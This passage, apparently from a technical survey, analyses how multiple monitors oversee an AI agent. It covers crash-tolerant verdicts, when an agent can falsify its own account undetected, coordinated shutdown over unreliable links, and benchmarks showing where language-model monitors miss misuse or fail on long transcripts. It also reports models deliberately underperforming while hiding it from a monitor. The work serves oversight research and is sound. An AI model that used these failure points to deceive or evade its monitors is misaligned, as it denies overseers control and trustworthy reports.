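If the monitors rebuild the record among themselves and pass on only a verdict, the recipient needs t + 1 matching verdicts, because t liars could all agree on a false one. Whoever gathers the reports could also distort the result. In Chainlink, a network that supplies prices to programs on blockchains, a rotating leader selects which observations go into each report. Rodríguez and colleagues cite an analysis that found a dishonest leader could shift the reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47% without leaving a detectable trace.

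### Why two or three opinions may not be enough

A team may have no reliable coordinator to gather the evidence. Suppose the monitors post what they saw on a shared board, read the board, and each announce an opinion. Any of them may have crashed, so none can safely wait for the others. An outsider then has to work out from the opinions alone whether the agent broke the rule.

Two opinions, "violation" and "no violation", can fail even in the running example. Let each monitor judge the entries on the board when it reads them, and assume no approval until it sees one:

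| Run | Order of posting | R's opinion | S's opinion | A's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (violation) | R, A, S | no violation | violation | no violation |
| 111 (permitted) | R, S, A | no violation | violation | no violation |

In run 110, R and A read the board before S posts the message, so only S sees the violation. In run 111, S sees the file read and the message but not yet the approval, while A sees all three. The monitors' opinions are the same in both runs, although only run 110 is a violation.

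Adding a third opinion, "approved", solves this. A monitor announces it if it sees an approval. If any monitor announces "approved", the outsider concludes that the run was permitted. If none does but at least one announces "violation", the outsider concludes that the run was a violation. The monitor that posts last sees all the entries, so at least one opinion is based on all the evidence.

The third opinion is useful because the correct verdict changes as evidence comes in. A file read alone is permitted, adding a message makes the run a violation, and adding an approval makes it permitted again. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, call the length of the longest such sequence the rule's *alternation number*, which is three here. They prove that k + 1 opinions are always enough for a rule with alternation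 number k, and that some such rules need at least k. With n monitors, some rules need n + 1 opinions and none needs more. In one of their examples, checking that several processes have chosen the same leader from among themselves requires exactly three opinions.

These results concern a single state of the system. *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, extends them to rules about a sequence of states. A single monitor commonly uses four verdicts: permanently satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and permanently violated. With these, one monitor that sees everything can check the rule that every request must be acknowledged and no acknowledgement may come before its request. But two monitors that may crash cannot reliably check two such rules at once with the same four verdicts. For instance, a monitor that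 has seen only an acknowledgement should not announce a permanent violation, because the other may have seen the request. In this setting, some rules with alternation number k need at least k + 1 verdicts, and 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 are always enough.

Both papers assume that the system does not change while the monitors form their opinions. A harness could ensure this by pausing the agent after each step. *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) drops this assumption and finds a much stricter limit. Monitors can then decide only rules that do not depend on the real-time order of events at different places. If one monitor sees approvals and another sees messages, they cannot check that an approval came before the message, however many opinions they may use and whatever those opinions mean.

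Timestamps help with some of these rules, if the company accepts a weaker guarantee. A monitor may then raise an alarm about a correct run, but only if it can show a faulty run that the same system could produce. The alarm still reveals a faulty system, but the monitor cannot always tell whether the run in question was faulty. Castañeda and Rodríguez also show that some rules cannot be checked even under weaker guarantees of this kind.

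### When the agent writes one of the records

Companies often ask an agent to explain what it did, or they read the reasoning it writes as it works. These records can contain facts that no log captures, but the agent controls them. The coordinator knows in advance which records to distrust, unlike when one of the monitors is lying and it doesn't know which.

Mahran calls each source of evidence a *channel* and determines exactly how much an agent can misrepresent through a channel it controls. The agent can make that channel show anything, while the others show the truth. The coordinator cross-checks the channels, accepting a set of records only if some possible trajectory would produce all of them. Suppose the actual trajectory is t, and the agent wants the coordinator to conclude that it was u, which the true records could tell apart from t. Mahran's *redundancy bound* states:

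*The agent can pass t off as u exactly when t and u look the same on every channel it does not control and different on the channel it does control.*

1. The other channels show the truth about t, so any trajectory that passes the cross-check must look like t on all of them. If u also looks different from t overall, the difference must be on the agent's channel.
2. Conversely, suppose t and u look the same on every other channel. The agent writes the record that u would have produced. All the records then fit u, so the coordinator accepts them.

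For example, suppose the agent has read Ash's file. The harness keeps a log that the agent cannot write to, and this log shows that the agent read a customer file but not whose. The coordinator compares the log with the agent's own account:

| The agent's account | Does it fit the log? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I read Ash's file" | yes | accepted, true |
| "I read Birch's file" | yes | accepted, false |
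| "I read only the price list" | no | rejected |

The agent can lie about which customer file it read but not about whether it read one. If the log also named the customer, it would expose the lie about Birch. Asking the agent for a more detailed explanation would not expose the lie, because the agent would write that explanation too.

The bound implies that the agent's account can't mislead the coordinator about whether there was a violation if the other channels together settle the question. Otherwise, some violation looks the same on all of those channels as a permitted run, and the agent can write whatever account would fit that run. When the agent may be dishonest, the coordinator can therefore rely on a verdict only if the other monitors have distributed knowledge of it without the agent's account. The account is still useful for finding leads, and a contradiction between it and the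 logs is a warning.

Mahran's result depends on someone comparing the agent's account with the log, and on the other channels continuing to show the truth whatever the agent writes. Without the comparison, even the claim about the price list will be accepted. If the agent can delete entries from the file log, it controls that channel too, and only the remaining channels limit what it can hide.

A model's written reasoning and its final answer do not meet the second condition, because the model produces both. Comparing them can still expose the model, because changing one may also change the other. Mahran discusses experiments by Li and colleagues in which models deliberately did badly on tests while a monitor compared their reasoning with their answers. When the models had no information about the monitor, it approved 2–6% of the attempts that succeeded in lowering the score. When they had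 that information and tried to hide what they were doing, it approved 16–36%, so it still caught most of these attempts. Trying to hide the underperformance also made most models less successful at it.

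## Common knowledge: acting together and reaching agreement

In most of the cases so far, only one party, usually the coordinator, needed to know whether the agent broke a rule. But some responses require several parties to act together. If one monitor controls the agent's access to files and another controls its outgoing mail, both must act to shut the agent out completely, and it may be dangerous for either to act alone. Each monitor then has to know what the other will do, which depends on what the other knows.

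### From "everyone knows" to common knowledge

Halpern and Moses put infinitely many rungs between "everyone knows" and the top of their ladder. Write E φ for "everyone in the group knows φ". Then E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, E³φ adds another "everyone knows that", and so on. Common knowledge, written C φ, requires all of these:

C φ holds exactly when E^k φ holds for every k = 1, 2, 3, ...

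The levels of group knowledge, from weakest to strongest, are distributed knowledge, someone knows, everyone knows, E², E³ and so on, with common knowledge above them all.

In run 001 of the running example, E holds but E² fails. The agent read no customer file, sent nothing and had an approval, so R, S and A all know that there was no violation. But R doesn't know that S knows this. R saw only that the agent read no file, so R considers 010 possible, in which the agent sent a message without approval. In 010, S could not rule out the violation 110.

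This argument followed a chain in which R cannot distinguish 001 from 010 and S cannot distinguish 010 from 110. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it is true of every trajectory that such a chain can reach, with any number of links and any of the monitors supplying them. In the running example, chains connect all eight trajectories, so a fact is common knowledge only if it is true of all eight, which rules out everything the monitors learn from their logs.

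Nobody checks infinitely many levels one by one. Suppose the coordinator tells all the monitors in one meeting that the agent broke a rule, and call this situation X. In X, everyone knows that the agent broke a rule and also that they are in X, and every level follows from these two facts. Halpern and Moses therefore also define common knowledge as a *fixed point*. C φ is the weakest condition X that satisfies

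X holds exactly when everyone knows both φ and X.

"Weakest" is necessary because other conditions satisfy this too, including one that never holds.

### Two monitors and an unreliable link

Suppose R can cut off the agent's access to files and S can block its mail. If S acts alone, the agent may notice that its mail fails and delete files. If R acts alone, the agent can still mail out what it has already read. The company therefore wants R and S to act at the same moment or not at all. They communicate over a link that may lose any message, and if no message gets through, neither acts. This is the *coordinated attack* problem from computer science, in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

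Suppose R decides that they should shut the agent out at noon, and that every message happens to arrive.

1. R sends "revoke at noon", and S receives it. R doesn't know that it arrived, and S would not act without it, so R cannot safely act yet.
2. S sends an acknowledgement, and R receives it. R now knows that S has the order. But S doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived, and R would not act without it, so S cannot safely act.
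3. R acknowledges the acknowledgement. Now R doesn't know whether this latest message arrived, and S would not act without it.

Each message adds one level of knowledge, and whoever sent the latest one is always in doubt. A cleverer exchange would not help, as a short proof shows:

1. Suppose a protocol guarantees that R and S only ever act together, and that in some runs they do act. Among those runs, take one in which the fewest messages arrive before noon. At least one arrives, since otherwise neither monitor would act.
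2. Now suppose the link loses the last of these messages and everything sent after it. The sender of that message sees exactly what it saw before, so it still acts at noon.
3. By the guarantee, the other monitor acts too. But fewer messages arrived in this run than in the one chosen in step 1, which is a contradiction.

So if R and S never act alone, they never act at all.

The reason is that acting together requires common knowledge. Under a correct protocol, whenever R acts, it also acts in every other run that fits its view, and S acts with it in each one. So R knows that both are acting, and by the same argument S knows it too. This is true every time they act, so each also knows that the other knows, and so on at every level. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can get lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages.

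A shared clock gives the monitors some common knowledge without exchanging messages, because at noon it is common knowledge that it is noon. The company could arrange in advance for all the agent's access to expire at noon, and the monitors would then act together. But by the same proof, the monitors could not safely call off the expiry over an unreliable link.

### How close the monitors can get

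Halpern and Moses prove the same impossibility for messages that are sure to arrive but can take any length of time. Even a small uncertainty about delay can prevent common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either instantly or after exactly one second, and R sends S an order without a timestamp. After one second, R knows that S has the order. But S can't tell how long the message took, so it has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that R knows this. Since the message may have taken a second to arrive, R has to wait until two seconds after sending to be sure that S has reached this point. Every further round of "R knows that S knows" takes another second, so the monitors never reach common knowledge.

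The order does not become common knowledge because the message delay is uncertain. If every message took exactly one second, the order would become common knowledge one second after R sent it. Real networks and clocks are always somewhat imprecise, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no new fact can become common knowledge in practice. This applies even to people in one room, who may not take in an announcement at exactly the same instant.

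Monitors can attain weaker forms of common knowledge, which replace "everyone knows" in the fixed-point definition with other conditions. Everyone may come to know φ within an interval of length ε, eventually, or when their own clocks show time T. Halpern and Moses call these forms ε-common, eventual and timestamped common knowledge, respectively.

| What the network guarantees | What an order to revoke can become | How closely the monitors can act together |
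|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since any message may get lost | none of these | no guarantee |
| Every message arrives, but after any delay | eventual common knowledge | each acts at some time |
| Every broadcast reaches all monitors within ε of one another | ε-common knowledge | at most ε apart |
| Delays have a known limit, and clocks differ by at most δ | timestamped common knowledge | at the same clock reading, at most δ apart |
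| Delays have a known limit, and clocks are identical | common knowledge | at the same moment |

Suppose messages take at most two seconds and the two clocks differ by at most a tenth of a second. If R sends "revoke at noon" at 11:59:50, the order will arrive by 11:59:52.1 on both clocks, and the monitors will act within a tenth of a second of each other. That gap is probably small enough for an agent that needs a second or more to choose each action, but perhaps not for a script the agent has left running.

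As the first row of the table shows, if the link can lose messages, the monitors cannot even guarantee that when one of them acts, the other eventually will. They can still make failure unlikely. If R sends ten copies of the order and the link loses each independently with probability 10%, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. This calculation does not apply if the agent can jam the link, because the losses are then not independent and all ten copies can fail together.

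### When oversight needs common knowledge

A coordinator that can stop the agent by itself needs only its own knowledge. If every tool call passes through the harness and the coordinator can halt the harness, it does not matter what the monitors know about one another. Monitors also do not need common knowledge if each can safely act alone, for instance by holding back one suspicious message.

Separate parties need common knowledge when they must act at the same time and one acting alone would do harm. For example, an agent with accounts at several companies might move its work elsewhere as soon as one of them closed its account. A single organisation can often avoid this problem by design. If its file server and mail server both check the same credential before every action, it can shut the agent out of both by revoking that credential. Independent companies may share no such credential,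 in which case they will have to coordinate.

*Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) studies how quickly a group can do this. Clocks agree and message delays have a known limit, so time divides into rounds. All n members must make the same decision in the same round, although up to t of them may crash. A message fails to arrive only if its sender crashes. Under these assumptions, the members still working can attain common knowledge.

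In *FloodSet*, one of the methods they analyse, each member starts with a vote and in every round sends everyone the set of votes it has heard of. Suppose only R votes to revoke, and R crashes in the first round after its message has reached S but not A, so S and A have different sets. In the second round, S passes R's vote on to A. If only one of the three can crash, S and A can now act together under an agreed rule, such as revoking if anyone voted to.

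In general, t + 1 rounds are enough. At most t of them contain a crash, so at least one does not, and after that round everyone still working has the same set. Alpturer and colleagues prove that the earliest possible time with these messages is the smaller of t + 1 and n − 1. So three monitors need only two rounds even if two of them may crash. If S also crashes before reaching A, A is the only monitor left, so there can be no disagreement.

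When at most t members can crash, a group can sometimes decide sooner by tracking who has crashed, because each early crash leaves fewer possible crashes to cause confusion later. Dwork and Moses found the fastest possible protocol of this kind, but its messages grow with t. Alpturer and colleagues replace the list of crashed members with a single-number estimate, and their protocol decides at most one round later. For a handful of monitors, message size matters little compared with the assumption that at most t of them fail. An agent that can disable more than t monitors, or block messages from working ones, invalidates the guarantee.

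### What another monitor's silence means

To act on what a colleague has *not* reported, a monitor must also know something about that colleague. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see. He then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both say no. Alice now reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known that he was muddy. Since he said no, she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, so when their father asks again, both say yes.

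Without the announcement, Bob would have said no whether or not Alice was muddy, and Alice would have learned nothing from his answer. She would not have known that Bob knew somebody was muddy. If their father had told each child privately, neither would have learned anything new.

The same applies to monitors whose alarms stand unless someone objects. In the earlier example of the finance and legal departments, the finance monitor raises an alarm when it sees the agent open a document, and the legal monitor objects if it has seen a sign-off. If the legal department changes its monitor to report sign-offs in a daily summary instead, every finance document with a proper sign-off causes a false alarm, even though every log is accurate and every message arrives.

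Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, develop a logic for such cases that can specify who knows whose strategy. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. In their simplest example, one agent chooses between two actions that lead to different outcomes. An observer who knows the agent's strategy knows which outcome will follow, but without that knowledge an observer can only narrow it down to the two.

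Further levels can matter. In the card game Hanabi, where players cooperate without seeing their own cards, some moves are safe only if the player knows that their partner knows their strategy and will draw the right conclusion. Sierra Miranda and Studer show that when a group has to settle on one of two values, its members' strategies must be common knowledge.

The easiest way to achieve this is to install the reporting rules in every monitor before the run starts. Halpern and Moses note that whatever every processor is guaranteed to have by being part of the system is common knowledge. Changing the rules during a run is harder, because the message announcing the new rules may arrive late or get lost. A company could set a time for the change well in advance and have each monitor include the version of its current rules in its regular beacon. The coordinator would then not interpret a monitor's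 silence by rules that the monitor no longer uses.

### Agreement without pooled evidence

Monitors could also exchange their conclusions until they agree. Suppose each monitor reports the probability that the agent broke a rule. It starts from a *prior*, the probabilities it assigned before seeing its log, and updates them by the laws of probability. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, builds on a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976:

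*If two people have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that one assigns probability p to an event and the other assigns probability q, then p = q.*

The proof uses the chains from the definition of common knowledge:

1. Take all the trajectories that chains can reach from the actual one. R's view divides this set into groups, each of which lies entirely inside it.
2. R's probability is common knowledge, so it is p in every one of these groups. The probability of a violation in the whole set is therefore also p.
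3. By the same reasoning about S's groups, it is q. Both monitors use the same prior, so p = q.

Exchanging probabilities sometimes reveals all the evidence. If the eight trajectories of the running example are equally likely, each monitor reports a 25% probability of a violation in run 110, because one of the four trajectories it considers possible is a violation. Like three verdicts of "unknown", three reports of 25% can occur only in run 110, so all the monitors then raise their probability to 100%.

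In the parity example, each of two monitors sees one bit, and a violation means that the bits differ. Exchanging probabilities doesn't help here, because each monitor reports 50% whatever it has seen. It is therefore common knowledge from the start that both will report 50%, and they can repeat this forever without learning anything. If they shared their bits, they would know immediately whether there was a violation. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows more generally that people can have common knowledge of each other's probabilities without arriving at the probability they would reach by sharing their information directly.

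They also found that such cases are rare, in the sense that for almost all priors a single exchange of probabilities is as good as an exchange of evidence. Almost any imbalance makes each monitor's probability depend on what it saw. Suppose the bits are 00 in 25.1% of runs, 11 in 24.9%, and each of the two violations in 25%. A monitor then reports about 49.9% if it sees a 0 and 50.1% if it sees a 1, so the exact number reveals the bit. But if the monitors round to whole percentages, both report 50% again. Real monitors report rounded or noisy scores, so a company should not assume from their agreement that they have pooled their evidence.

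Repeating the same number doesn't prove that the conversation is over either. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for many steps and then suddenly agree. Each person learns from the other's repetition because it rules out possibilities in which the other would have changed their mind.

### What agreement costs and what it achieves

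Aaronson proves a limit on how long the monitors would have to talk, which Aumann's theorem does not provide. If two monitors take turns announcing their current probabilities, 1/(δε²) messages are always enough to bring those probabilities within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε and δ both 0.1, that is 1,000 messages, no matter how long the logs are.

The proof tracks the average square of the monitors' estimates over all possible runs. New evidence tends to push estimates towards 0 or 1, which raises this average. As long as the monitors are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each message raises it by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, so this disagreement must end within 1/(δε²) messages.

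Instead of sending exact probabilities, each monitor can report only whether its estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an imaginary listener who hears the whole conversation but has seen no logs. Aaronson's upper bound on the number of messages is then about 3,000 times as large, though he did not try to reduce this factor.

This seems to require remarkably little communication. The number of bits needed to find out whether two lists share a record grows in proportion to the number of records, but the limit on the bits needed to agree about the probability does not grow at all. Agreement requires less because the monitors don't have to be right. As Aaronson points out, two people who ignored their evidence and both said 1/2 would agree without exchanging any messages. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a 2024 work that discusses his result, examines when the estimate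 that people agree on is approximately correct.

In August 2026, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues gave a partly discouraging answer in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*. Their monitors recommend actions instead of reporting probabilities, and a coordinator receives a reward that depends on the action it takes. In an example adapted from theirs, the agent has tampered with one of 100 accounts, numbered 0 to 99. Each of two monitors has a random number from 0 to 99, and the last two digits of the numbers' sum identify the account. Given only one of the numbers, all the accounts are equally likely. If catching tampering with account 0 is worth slightly more, both monitors recommend checking account 0. They agree immediately and permanently, and are right 1% of the time. Sending the coordinator both numbers would take 14 bits and always identify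 the account.

They also prove that agreement cannot do much worse than this if the decision is simple enough. Let K be the smallest number of rectangles, as in communication complexity, into which one can divide the combinations of views so that knowing the rectangle is enough to earn an expected reward α. Once N monitors are in *lasting agreement*, meaning that no further round could change anyone's recommendation, they earn at least

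α / K^((N − 1)/N),

provided that no reward is negative. For two monitors and K = 4, this is half of α. For K = 10,000, it is 1% of α with two monitors but only about 0.025% with ten. Agreement therefore guarantees less as the same evidence is spread over more monitors.

Reaching lasting agreement can also take far longer than sending the useful facts. Suppose two monitors each count the entries in a different log. The logs should have the same number of entries, but the counts, which range from 1 to 1,000, may differ by one. The monitors have to report whether the counts are equal. Suppose also that each pair of equal counts is 1.5 times as likely as each pair that differs by one. A monitor with a count of 400 then puts the chance of equality at 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, and reports "different". A monitor with a count of 1 or 1,000 puts the chance at 60%, because the other count can differ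 in only one direction, and reports "equal".

If both counts are 400, both monitors say "different" from the start, and both are wrong. Each time they repeat it, they rule out the lowest and highest counts still possible. After about 400 rounds, 400 is the lowest count still possible, and they switch to "equal". They could have settled the question with two bits if each had said whether its count was odd or even.

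Designing the monitors' messages in advance is therefore better. Bedaywi and colleagues give an algorithm for this. If some protocol achieves a good result with c bits, the algorithm finds one that does almost as well, using a number of bits that depends on c and the required accuracy but not on the number of possible views. That number of bits can grow exponentially with c, and they show that for perfect decisions some such growth is unavoidable unless P = NP. The algorithm also needs the probability of every pair of views and takes time polynomial in the number of views. Agent logs can vary in far too many ways for this, so a company would first have to reduce each log to a few features.

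### Many questions, many monitors and different priors

Aaronson's bound for two monitors concerns a single question. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends the analysis to people and AI systems that must agree on many questions at once, and doesn't assume that they start with the same prior. Six quantities appear in the results:

- M is the number of questions, such as the rules that the agent may have broken.
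- N is the number of participants, here the monitors.
- ε and δ are the permitted gap and the permitted chance of exceeding it, as before.
- D is the number of possible states of the world for each question.
- ν measures how far apart the monitors' priors are. For two priors, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each state. If one monitor puts the chance of a violation at 1% and another at 3%, ν is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04.

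Nayebi proves three lower bounds on the bits that the monitors must exchange in the worst case, ignoring constant factors:

| Protocols covered | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| All protocols | M · N² · log(1/ε) |
| Protocols that leave the monitors' beliefs no further apart than their priors were | M · N² · (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Protocols in which each bit shifts the evidence by a limited factor and the monitors first construct a common prior by a standard method | M · N² · (D · ν + log(1/ε)) |

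With 20 rules, ten monitors and ε = 0.01, the general bound is on the order of 13,000 bits. An earlier version, Nayebi (2025), proves this bound with a uniform common prior, so starting from the same beliefs is not enough to avoid it. Different priors can make the bound much higher. If each question depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, D is about a million, and with ν = 0.1 the last bound is on the order of 210 million bits.

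These are worst cases. If the question concerns the average of the monitors' readings, for example, each can send one number to a coordinator and receive the answer, so total communication grows in proportion to N instead of N². Nayebi also shows that monitors that learn about each other's priors by sampling may need at least on the order of 1/ν samples. If two monitors disagree only about something that happens once in a million runs, they may need around a million samples to discover the disagreement.

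Aumann's theorem and Aaronson's bounds assume a common prior. So does the model of Bedaywi and colleagues, in which everyone knows how likely each combination of views is. Bedaywi and colleagues do mention newer agreement protocols that need no priors. Nayebi allows priors to differ but still assumes that every monitor knows which states the others can tell apart.

Two copies of one model with the same instructions may have nearly the same prior. A mail filter, a security analyst and a language model from another company almost certainly do not, so they may disagree even after pooling all their evidence. Suppose two monitors have read every log and agree that the evidence is 100 times as likely if the run was a violation as if it was not. If one started out believing that one run in a thousand is a violation and the other that one in ten is, they will put the probability of a violation at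 about 9% and 92%. Their disagreement doesn't prove that evidence is missing, just as agreement wouldn't prove that they had pooled it.

Aaronson's analysis suggests a way to test for a common prior. If two monitors share a prior and one announces 90%, the other's next estimate should be 90% on average. If the replies are consistently lower, the monitors have different priors or at least one is not updating correctly. The earlier scheme of adding up scores avoids disagreement over priors because the coordinator applies a single one. The monitors may still differ over how likely a given log is when the agent behaves well, and only labelled runs can resolve that disagreement.

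## How well language-model monitors use the evidence they see

Under the definition of knowledge used so far, a monitor knows everything that follows from its view. If φ is true in every trajectory that fits the view, and φ implies ψ, then ψ is true in all of those trajectories, so the monitor also knows ψ. Fagin and colleagues call this property *logical omniscience*, and no real monitor has it. Suppose the agent writes a 10,000-line program that copies customer files to an outside address on the last day of each month. Under this definition, a monitor that sees the source code knows that the program copies the files, even if the monitor is a language model that didn't notice the copying.

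The alternative is *algorithmic knowledge*, where a monitor knows only what its procedure can work out. The procedure takes the monitor's view and a question, and returns "yes", "no" or "unknown". It is *sound* if its definite answers always follow from the view, and *complete* if it gives a definite answer whenever the view determines the answer. The ideal monitor in the earlier sections is both sound and complete, but a language model is not guaranteed to be either.

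### Which results carry over

Impossibility results hold for weaker reasoners too. If a good run and a bad run give a monitor the same view, any procedure receives the same input in both. A model that samples its answers therefore has the same chance of giving each answer in both runs. The bound based on total variation distance also applies to every detector.

Positive results guarantee less, because joint observability means only that some function turns the pooled views into the right verdict. In the example of approvals and executions, this function compares two counts, which takes a few lines of code. A language model that has both logs can still miscount and reach the wrong verdict.

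Monitors that are sound but sometimes overlook things will report "unknown" when they could have been definite. As a result, *alarm if anyone knows* misses more violations, though it still raises no false alarms, while *alarm unless cleared* raises more false alarms but still misses no violations. Three reports of "unknown" also no longer prove that run 110 occurred, because R may have overlooked the fact that the agent read no customer file. To infer anything from another monitor's "unknown", a monitor needs information about how reliably the other notices evidence, as well as what rules it follows.

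### Evidence without a procedure

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measures how much of the available evidence language models use. It divides a monitor's shortfall from perfect accuracy into three parts: the part due to information missing from the view, the part due to background knowledge the monitor lacks, and the part due to its failure to use the information and knowledge it has.

In the experiments, an assistant answers customers' questions about their own records, and a violation is an answer that contains another customer's data. Xu controls how visible the violations are. At one extreme, the total variation distance is 0 and the leaked value looks just like a correct one. At the other, the distance is 1 and the leaked value is always of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address.

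When the distance was 0, no monitor could do better than chance, and nine models scored at chance. When it was 1, a 20-line program was right every time, but the models averaged 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of this shortfall came from the models not knowing what to look for. Xu gave seven of them one added instruction, to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, and their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

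Another experiment used leaks that the session alone could not reveal and supplied the missing evidence separately. This is close to what happens when a coordinator receives a second log:

| Extra evidence | Accuracy without a comparison rule | Accuracy with a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (with the rule, the monitor imagines a second run) | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A real second run, with other customers' data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
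| The customer's true record | 68.2% | 100% |

Neither the evidence nor the rule was enough alone, so a coordinator that receives two logs and a general request to look for problems may do little better than one that receives a single log.

When Xu let the models answer "cannot verify", they did so in only 12.6% of the cases that the evidence could not settle. One model approved 98% of the leaks, and another blocked 81% of the clean sessions. Such monitors are unsound, so none of the guarantees for three-valued verdicts apply to them.

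The models in Xu's study, which range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are far behind today's best, and most of the sessions were synthetic. Current models may well do much better without the extra instruction. But monitors also fall short in real use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an agent that takes orders for food and drink companies in South-East Asia. The agent's built-in language-model judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that human reviewers confirmed.

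### Reading one message or the whole run

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how a monitor's design affects what it catches. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts and covers two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In the other, an outsider hides an instruction in material that one of the agent's tools retrieves. The benchmark also includes benign runs and runs in which the agent refuses to continue.

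Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its *view*, meaning the part of the transcript it reads, its *cadence*, meaning the messages at which it gives a score, and its *scoring function*, which determines how suspicious each of those moments looks. They compared 17 configurations, of which 14 were prompts for general models and three used specialised safety classifiers. The table shows four of them, all running on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model:

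| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: ranking score | Caught | Caught in time | Hidden instructions: ranking score | Caught | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Everything so far; the agent's action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Everything so far; the intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | none | none |
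| Quotations picked from everything so far | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The ranking score is the chance that a harmful run looks more suspicious to the monitor than a benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the other columns, the monitor can flag at most 10% of benign runs. "None" means no threshold met this limit.

The first two monitors answer the same question at the same moments and differ only in how much they see. Reading everything so far reduced the share of missed harmful runs from 21.6% to 5.7% for split requests, and from 18.5% to 0.3% for hidden instructions. Pramod and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models. For hidden instructions, reading everything so far was better on all three measures with every model except the smallest, which has two billion parameters.

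Seeing more of the transcript did not help a monitor that was judging the wrong thing. The benign runs in the second half of the benchmark also contain a hidden instruction, which the agent reads and ignores. The monitor that judges the intent behind the tasks reacts to this instruction whether or not the agent follows it, so its ranking score was close to chance. The monitor that judges the agent's action was almost always right, using the same transcript.

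#### Flagging harm in time

Pramod and colleagues count a monitor's first flag as timely if it falls between the agent's first commitment to a harmful action and the step that completes the overall goal. This window typically lasts ten messages for split requests and two for hidden instructions.

Most of the untimely flags on split requests came too early, and at most 3% of harmful runs received their first flag too late. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of the early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message, which the benchmark does not yet count as harm. A company might want such a warning, so the low timing scores partly reflect the point at which the benchmark starts counting actions as harm.

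The timing scores in the table are also optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold after seeing the results. They then repeated the test 500 times with thresholds set in advance from separate benign runs. For split requests, the average share of timely flags was 35.9% for the monitor that reads quotations, 32.7% for the one that reads only the current message, and 26.0% for the one that reads everything and judges the action. The wider view still caught more harmful runs, but on this model it no longer had an advantage in timing.

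A 10% limit on false alarms is lenient for a company with many runs. At 2%, no threshold worked for five of the six combinations of the table's first three monitors and the two kinds of misuse. Most of the models also had trouble with refusals, flagging 28–48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, even when they were judging the agent's action.

### Long transcripts

The benchmark's runs are short, averaging about 30 messages for split requests. A coordinator that reads every log from a long run has a much harder task.

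Martin and Roger note in *Classifier Context Rot* that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while benchmarks for monitors rarely exceed 100,000. They tested how well Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 detect subtly dangerous actions. The models missed these actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. With the same increase, a monitor that misses 2% of such actions in short transcripts would miss 4% to 60% after 800,000 tokens.

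Longer transcripts can also cause false alarms. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) extended the runs of an agent that makes bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave benign runs higher suspicion scores on average than malicious ones, and no choice of threshold makes such scores reliable.

The length of the text and the position of the evidence also matter. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports on Jev, a model that outputs only a decision. On one set of tests, its accuracy fell from 93.5% for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% for texts of around 20,000. On another, it made least use of evidence near the middle of the text. Combining separate facts is harder than finding one. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), one model always found a single fact in a million characters, but even strong models lost more accuracy when they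 had to find and relate two facts, and the rule about customer files requires three.

These effects vary between models. When Xu lengthened sessions from 2 to 64 turns, two of seven models lost up to 39 percentage points, while the other five stayed level or improved. A company therefore has to test its own monitor on transcripts as long as those it will read.

Adding a monitor to a group never reduces the group's distributed knowledge, but it can reduce its algorithmic knowledge. If the coordinator receives another log of 300,000 routine entries, everything that followed from the pooled evidence still follows, but the coordinator may now overlook the one entry that matters.

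### Readers that make the same mistakes

A company could give the logs to several different models to try to catch what one model misses. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. The earlier formula for correlated scores gives the number of independent monitors that a team is equivalent to, and two studies have applied it to language models.

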